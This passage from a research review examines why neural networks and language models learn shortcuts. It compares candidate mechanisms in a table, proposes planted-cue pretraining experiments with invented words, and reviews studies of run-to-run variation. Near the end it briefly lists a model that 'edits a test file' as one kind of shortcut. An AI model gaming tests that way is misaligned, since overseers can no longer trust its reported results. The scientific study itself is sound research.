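A theory that covered both supervised training and reinforcement learning would still need a test of whether it explains anything. Biderman and colleagues propose one for machine learning in general. People who understand how training produces a property should be able to *predict* it from the training setup, ideally before the run begins. They should also be able to *intervene* in a run that is heading for a bad result, and to *design* training that reliably produces the result they want. Scaling laws have made it routine to predict a model's loss, but nobody can yet predict which shortcuts a language model will learn from its training setup alone.

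Success at all three would not be enough. Biderman and colleagues warn that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without showing what causes it, and that a search through enough training settings can find one that works for unknown reasons. Using large learning rates to reduce reliance on shortcuts is partly an example of the second problem, because the effect is better established than its cause.

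Researchers can get better evidence by changing the supposed cause, or by predicting a detail that rival explanations would not. Pezeshki and colleagues changed the supposed cause by penalising large outputs, and the network again learned the curved boundary. Kawata and colleagues predicted a distinguishing detail, the two wrong positions from which a model would copy.

### Six questions for each mechanism

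An explanation of shortcuts would have to answer these questions:

1. Which of the cues in the data does the model adopt?
2. When in training does it begin to use the cue?
3. How strongly does the cue move the answer when it conflicts with the core feature?
4. How does the result change with the size of the model and of the dataset?
5. How does an earlier stage of training, such as pretraining, change what a later stage teaches?
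6. When, if ever, does the model stop relying on the cue?

The table compares the mechanisms on these questions. "Proved" means a theorem or derivation covers a simplified model. "Observed" means results from language models fit the mechanism but may have other causes. "Small networks" means the evidence comes only from small networks, including small transformers trained on artificial tasks. "Silent" means nobody has derived or tested an answer.

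| Mechanism | Which cue | When learned | How strongly | Scale | Earlier stages | When abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Observed | Silent | Silent | Small networks | Observed | Small networks |
| Availability | Proved and observed | Proved and observed | Small networks | Small networks | Observed | Silent |
| Suppression | Silent | Silent | Proved | Silent | Silent | Proved for one idealised unit |
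| Data diversity | Proved | Silent | Proved | Proved for data size | Silent | Small networks |
| Limited depth | Silent | Silent | Silent | Proved | Silent | Silent |
| Reward feedback | Proved and observed | Proved and observed | Observed | Silent | Observed | Observed |

Description length and availability share much of their evidence because researchers have estimated both with the same coding method. Description length doesn't explain how strongly a model relies on each cue, because under that theory the model selects one rule and drops the others. Suppression explains how long a dominant cue stays dominant, but not which cue becomes dominant.

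The row for reward feedback is the most complete, but it applies only to reinforcement learning. None of the entries under "Scale" was observed in language models, where the evidence on the effect of size is mixed.

### Planting a cue in pretraining

To test the mechanisms against one another, researchers would need to control the cue. They could add short passages to ordinary pretraining text, each ending in one of two invented words, "dax" or "wug". The core feature, which determines the correct word, would be whether the subject of the main verb is singular or plural. The cue would be whether the passage opens with "Today" or "Later", and it would predict the wrong word in a share λ of the passages. No other text would contain the invented words, so the researchers would know exactly how often the cue occurs and how often it is wrong.

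The experiment needs two sets of comparison runs. In one, the opening word carries no information (λ = 0.5), which shows how fast the model learns the core feature without competition. In the other, only the opening word predicts the ending, which shows how available the cue is by itself. Availability needs a separate measurement because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so measuring it in the main run would confound it with λ.

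The test passages should also include some whose opening word conflicts with the core feature and some whose opening word is neutral. A model that fails on the conflicting passages but succeeds on the neutral ones has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

| Change | Conflicting predictions |
|---|---|
| Lower λ, same number of passages | Description length: below a certain λ, the model keeps the shortcut however long it trains. Suppression: the core feature wins at any λ above zero, but later. |
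| More distinct passages, same λ and number of updates | Description length: the model switches to the core feature at a predictable number of passages. Suppression: no change, unless the model memorises counterexamples. |
| Cue made uninformative midway | Suppression: the model then learns the core feature much faster. Availability alone: it learns at the same speed as before. |
| Smaller batches | Evolutionary game: less reliance on the shortcut. Average gradient: no change. |
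| More varied positions, λ still zero | Data diversity: the model switches from position to content. Suppression: no change, because λ is the same. |
| More layers | Limited depth: no run learns the core feature below a minimum depth. Availability: deeper models rely more on the shortcut, if the result from small networks holds. |

Varying λ in ordinary pretraining would hardly separate description length from suppression. Under description length, the data needed to abandon the shortcut scales as 1/h(λ), where h(λ) is the number of bits per label needed to correct the shortcut's errors. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised suppression model, the training time needed depends mainly on 1/R, where R is the growth rate of the core weight. For small λ, both h and R are roughly proportional to λ·log(1/λ), so the two theories predict similar delays.

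| Change in λ | Growth in data needed (description length) | Growth in time needed (suppression) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 5.8 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 7.1 times | 6.8 times |

When a model sees each passage only once, more data also means more training. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one model on 10,000 distinct passages once and another on 2,500 passages four times. In the earlier invented example, with λ at 0.01, the exact rule began to give the shorter total description at about 5,900 examples. For rules of the same lengths, description length therefore predicts that the first model will use the core feature and the second will use the shortcut.

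The suppression hypothesis predicts the same result for both models as long as the second does not memorise its counterexamples. Comparing the second model's accuracy on counterexamples from its training data with its accuracy on new ones would show whether it has memorised them.

Researchers could also plant a second cue that requires memorising many opening phrases, to test whether more data eventually does harm, as it did in Marty and colleagues' image experiments.

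**Varying availability.** Hermann and colleagues varied both the strength of a feature's signal and its *nesting*, which they increased by passing the feature through random nonlinear layers that the network has to undo. Networks were biased towards the less nested feature. In text, researchers might strengthen the signal by repeating the opening word in every sentence, and increase nesting by making the cue depend on a combination of two words. At the same λ, the availability account predicts more reliance on the repeated cue and less on the combined one. The description-length account would probably predict the same if researchers measure description length by how quickly a network learns each cue, so this experiment does little to separate the two accounts.

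One experiment would change the data halfway through training so that the opening word no longer predicts the ending. The model should then unlearn this cue. At λ = 0.01, suppression leaves the core feature with about 4% of its original gradient, so that gradient should rise about 25-fold, and accuracy on passages with a neutral opening should climb much faster than before. If the two features do not compete, accuracy should climb at the same speed as before. If accuracy was already high on the neutral passages and recovers almost at once on the conflicting ones, the model only had to reweight features it had already learned. The optimiser Adam partly compensates for small gradients, so repeating the experiment with plain SGD would help to interpret a weak result.

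An experiment that varies batch size would need two comparisons, one with equal numbers of examples and one with equal numbers of updates, because smaller batches mean more updates for the same number of examples. If small batches reduce shortcut learning only in the first comparison, the extra updates are the likely cause. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem assumes large batches, so a benefit from small ones would not refute it.

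Testing the effect of varied positions needs a different planted task, such as copying a name that occurred earlier in the passage. Some models would be trained with the name at a fixed position for each passage length, and others with the name at varied distances. If the data-diversity account is right, adding trigger words should also raise the number of distances needed, which a simple preference for varied data would not imply.

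### The closest existing experiments

No published pretraining run appears to vary a planted cue in this way. The closest to a sweep of λ is *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), which uses fine-tuning. In one of its tasks, models judge maths solutions that come with an opinion of "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". At one setting, the "incorrect" opinion accompanies 95% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones, so a rule based on it has a λ of 0.05. Across the settings, the link between the opinion and whether the solution is right ranges from none to perfect. This design could test how strongly a cue affects the answer, but not when a model picks it up in pretraining.

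Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) trained small transformers from scratch and varied the surrounding text. The models had to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct, hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which here gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fitted every question in the training data, so λ was zero.

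The models also practised copying statements, and the kind of statement they copied determined which rule they learned. Some statements were *centre-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example. In the others, any extra clause came at the end. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule.

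This result is a problem for any theory that considers only the λ of the task itself. The questions contained no evidence against the shortcut, but the copying task rewarded tracking sentence structure. A planted-cue experiment would therefore need to measure how much models learn about the core feature from the rest of the text.

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five, the models memorised the structures and did not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable. With at least 50, the models reliably settled on a general rule. But when 99% of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, greater diversity led the models to settle on the shortcut. Diversity favoured general rules over memorisation, and the kind of sentence determined which rule the models learned. In Kawata and colleagues'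 copying task, these two effects coincide because the positional shortcut needs a separate link for each length.

Qin and colleagues' training runs differed widely even with the same data. In some runs, accuracy on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test swung up and down the whole time, while training loss and ordinary accuracy stayed steady. In the runs that settled, OOD accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%.

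Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this variation with 80 runs per setting. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs scored 0% on the OOD test and others scored 80 to 100%. When 90% did, most three-layer models scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but in some runs it was the wrong rule.

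They found similar clusters in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer and training it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the level of guessing. The training loss did not split into groups. The experiment tested learning of a format rather than a shortcut, but shortcut learning in a larger model could also vary between runs without affecting the training loss.

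Zhao and colleagues also tested models on adding numbers longer than those in training. One-layer models failed at every width tested, even though they were perfect on the training lengths. With more layers, some runs succeeded and others failed. This fits the limited-depth account, which predicts that models need a minimum number of layers, but not that every model with enough layers will succeed.

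A test of the mechanisms therefore needs many runs. If half of all runs adopt a shortcut, three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time. Researchers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten. Averages can also mislead, since a mean score of 50% may describe a group in which every run scored either 0% or 100%, so a theory should predict how often each outcome occurs. Qin and colleagues used artificial sentences in their experiments, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models.

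### What open checkpoints make possible

Public models such as Pythia come with their training text and copies saved throughout training. Researchers could use the text to count how often a natural cue such as "not" misleads, and the saved copies to find when a model begins to use it. They could also continue training an intermediate copy on altered text, so the cue-removal experiment would take much less compute than a new pretraining run.

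Biderman and colleagues report that intermediate copies of a model were better predictors of what the final model would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. The same may be true of shortcuts, although a single copy could be misleading because of the swings that Qin and colleagues observed.

Researchers working from saved copies cannot change the text a model has already seen. A natural cue also occurs alongside many others, so a link between its λ and the model's behaviour would be only a correlation. Methods that trace a behaviour back to particular training examples help only partly. As Biderman and colleagues point out, some estimate what would happen if one shuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected a particular run. A general theory requires the first kind of estimate, while explaining why one run took the shortcut requires the second.

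A first negative result should not settle the matter either. In the original Pythia study, researchers predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. They found no effect of order in their first experiments, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction.

### What the inside of a model can and cannot show

Internal measurements can help distinguish a model that lacks a feature from one that gives it too little weight, which behaviour alone does not always reveal. Researchers could also use them to test theories directly. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the group of hidden units that learned the core feature grew as λ rose. Researchers could look for a similar change in models trained on planted cues.

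Tracing a cue through a finished model, as Eshuijs and colleagues did for actors' names, shows how the cue affects the answer but not why the model learned to use it. The components involved may also differ between models. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of several model sizes and training stages in which the general mechanisms were consistent but the neurons involved changed. *Sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's activity into many separate features, can find different features when they start from different random weights, and can produce plausible features even for an untrained network.

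A feature inside a model may not improve its performance. Studies found that neurons that responded to only one class of image harmed performance and were left over from early training, although these neurons had seemed a promising way to explain how networks work. Small networks also often retain a shortcut after learning the core feature, so finding a cue inside a model does not show how much its answers depend on that cue.

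In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. This uncertainty is a reason to combine internal and behavioural evidence. Biderman and colleagues suggest that a claim about a mechanism should predict what a model does on new inputs where the mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail. Changing the mechanism during training is a stronger test. In one experiment they cite, researchers changed when a language model developed an internal representation of syntax and confirmed that this development led to the model's later improvement in grammar.

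### Should anyone expect a single theory?

Some researchers doubt that useful theories are possible because they consider networks too complex or their training too random. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics successfully use statistics to describe random processes, and that an approximate theory is worth having if it guides predictions better than after-the-fact description does. The addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues support this reply. Single runs seemed to improve suddenly with model size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually, except for a jump between two and three layers.

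The objection that shortcuts have too little in common is harder to answer. Decision rules are called shortcuts because of how they fail on a chosen test, and rules can fail in similar ways for unrelated reasons. A model that copies from the middle of a sequence, one that loses track of a minus sign and one that edits a test file may need three different explanations. The comparison of mechanisms is consistent with this view, since no mechanism answers all six questions.

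Several mechanisms can act in the same training run. Availability may give a cue an early advantage, suppression may determine how long that advantage lasts, and the variety of the data may determine how strong each rule is at the start. A combined theory would have to specify how these effects interact and which dominates under given conditions. To test such a theory, researchers could measure λ, availability and learning speed for one planted cue, then predict the results for a different cue and a larger model before training it. If these predictions failed even for similar cues, it would make more sense to develop separate theories.
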